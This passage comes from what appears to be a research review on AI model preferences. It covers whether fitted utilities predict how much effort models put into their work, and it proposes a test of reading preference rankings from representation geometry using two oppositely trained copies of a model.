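Consistent choices may also have little influence on what a model does elsewhere. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities that predicted 94% of held-out choices in seven models. They then asked the models to write essays, translations and other pieces for a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the piece won. Judges who didn't know the outcome preferred the piece written for the model's favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. When the researchers urged the models to do well, their pieces won 76.8% of the time, so the judges could detect extra effort.

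The models' work did get worse when the outcome was obviously harmful, so consequences can affect what they write. Mazeika and colleagues also found that in open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option over 60% of the time. Fitted utilities therefore seem to be better at predicting what a model will choose than how hard it will work. The tasks Gilg and colleagues used may be a better basis for studying preferences than hypothetical states of the world, because the model had to carry out the task it chose.

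### Predicting a ranking in advance

No published study appears to have read a model's preferences from the arrangement of its representations alone. One obstacle is that distances between points don't show which end of an axis the model favours. If a model reversed all its preferences, its representations could keep the same arrangement. Assuming that the model prefers the end researchers label "harmless" would be wrong for Gemma's evil character.

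To show that geometry reveals what a model prefers, researchers would have to choose a rule for turning geometry into a ranking, apply it to a new model, and record the ranking before observing any of that model's choices. A ranking of 64 activities would give 2,016 pairwise predictions. A random ranking would get about half of them right, but a text encoder with no access to the model's activations would probably do much better, because so many preferences are obvious from the wording of the activities.

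A fairer test would use two copies of a model, trained to have opposite preferences on certain pairs of tasks, such as writing poems and formatting tables. Any method that uses only the text must make the same prediction for both copies, so it would be right about one and wrong about the other, and its accuracy would be exactly 50%. If a rule based only on geometry got 80% of these pairs right across many such copies, it would have detected something about preferences that isn't in the text. The test should include only pairs on which each copy chooses consistently across wordings and orders, because otherwise there is no stable preference to predict.
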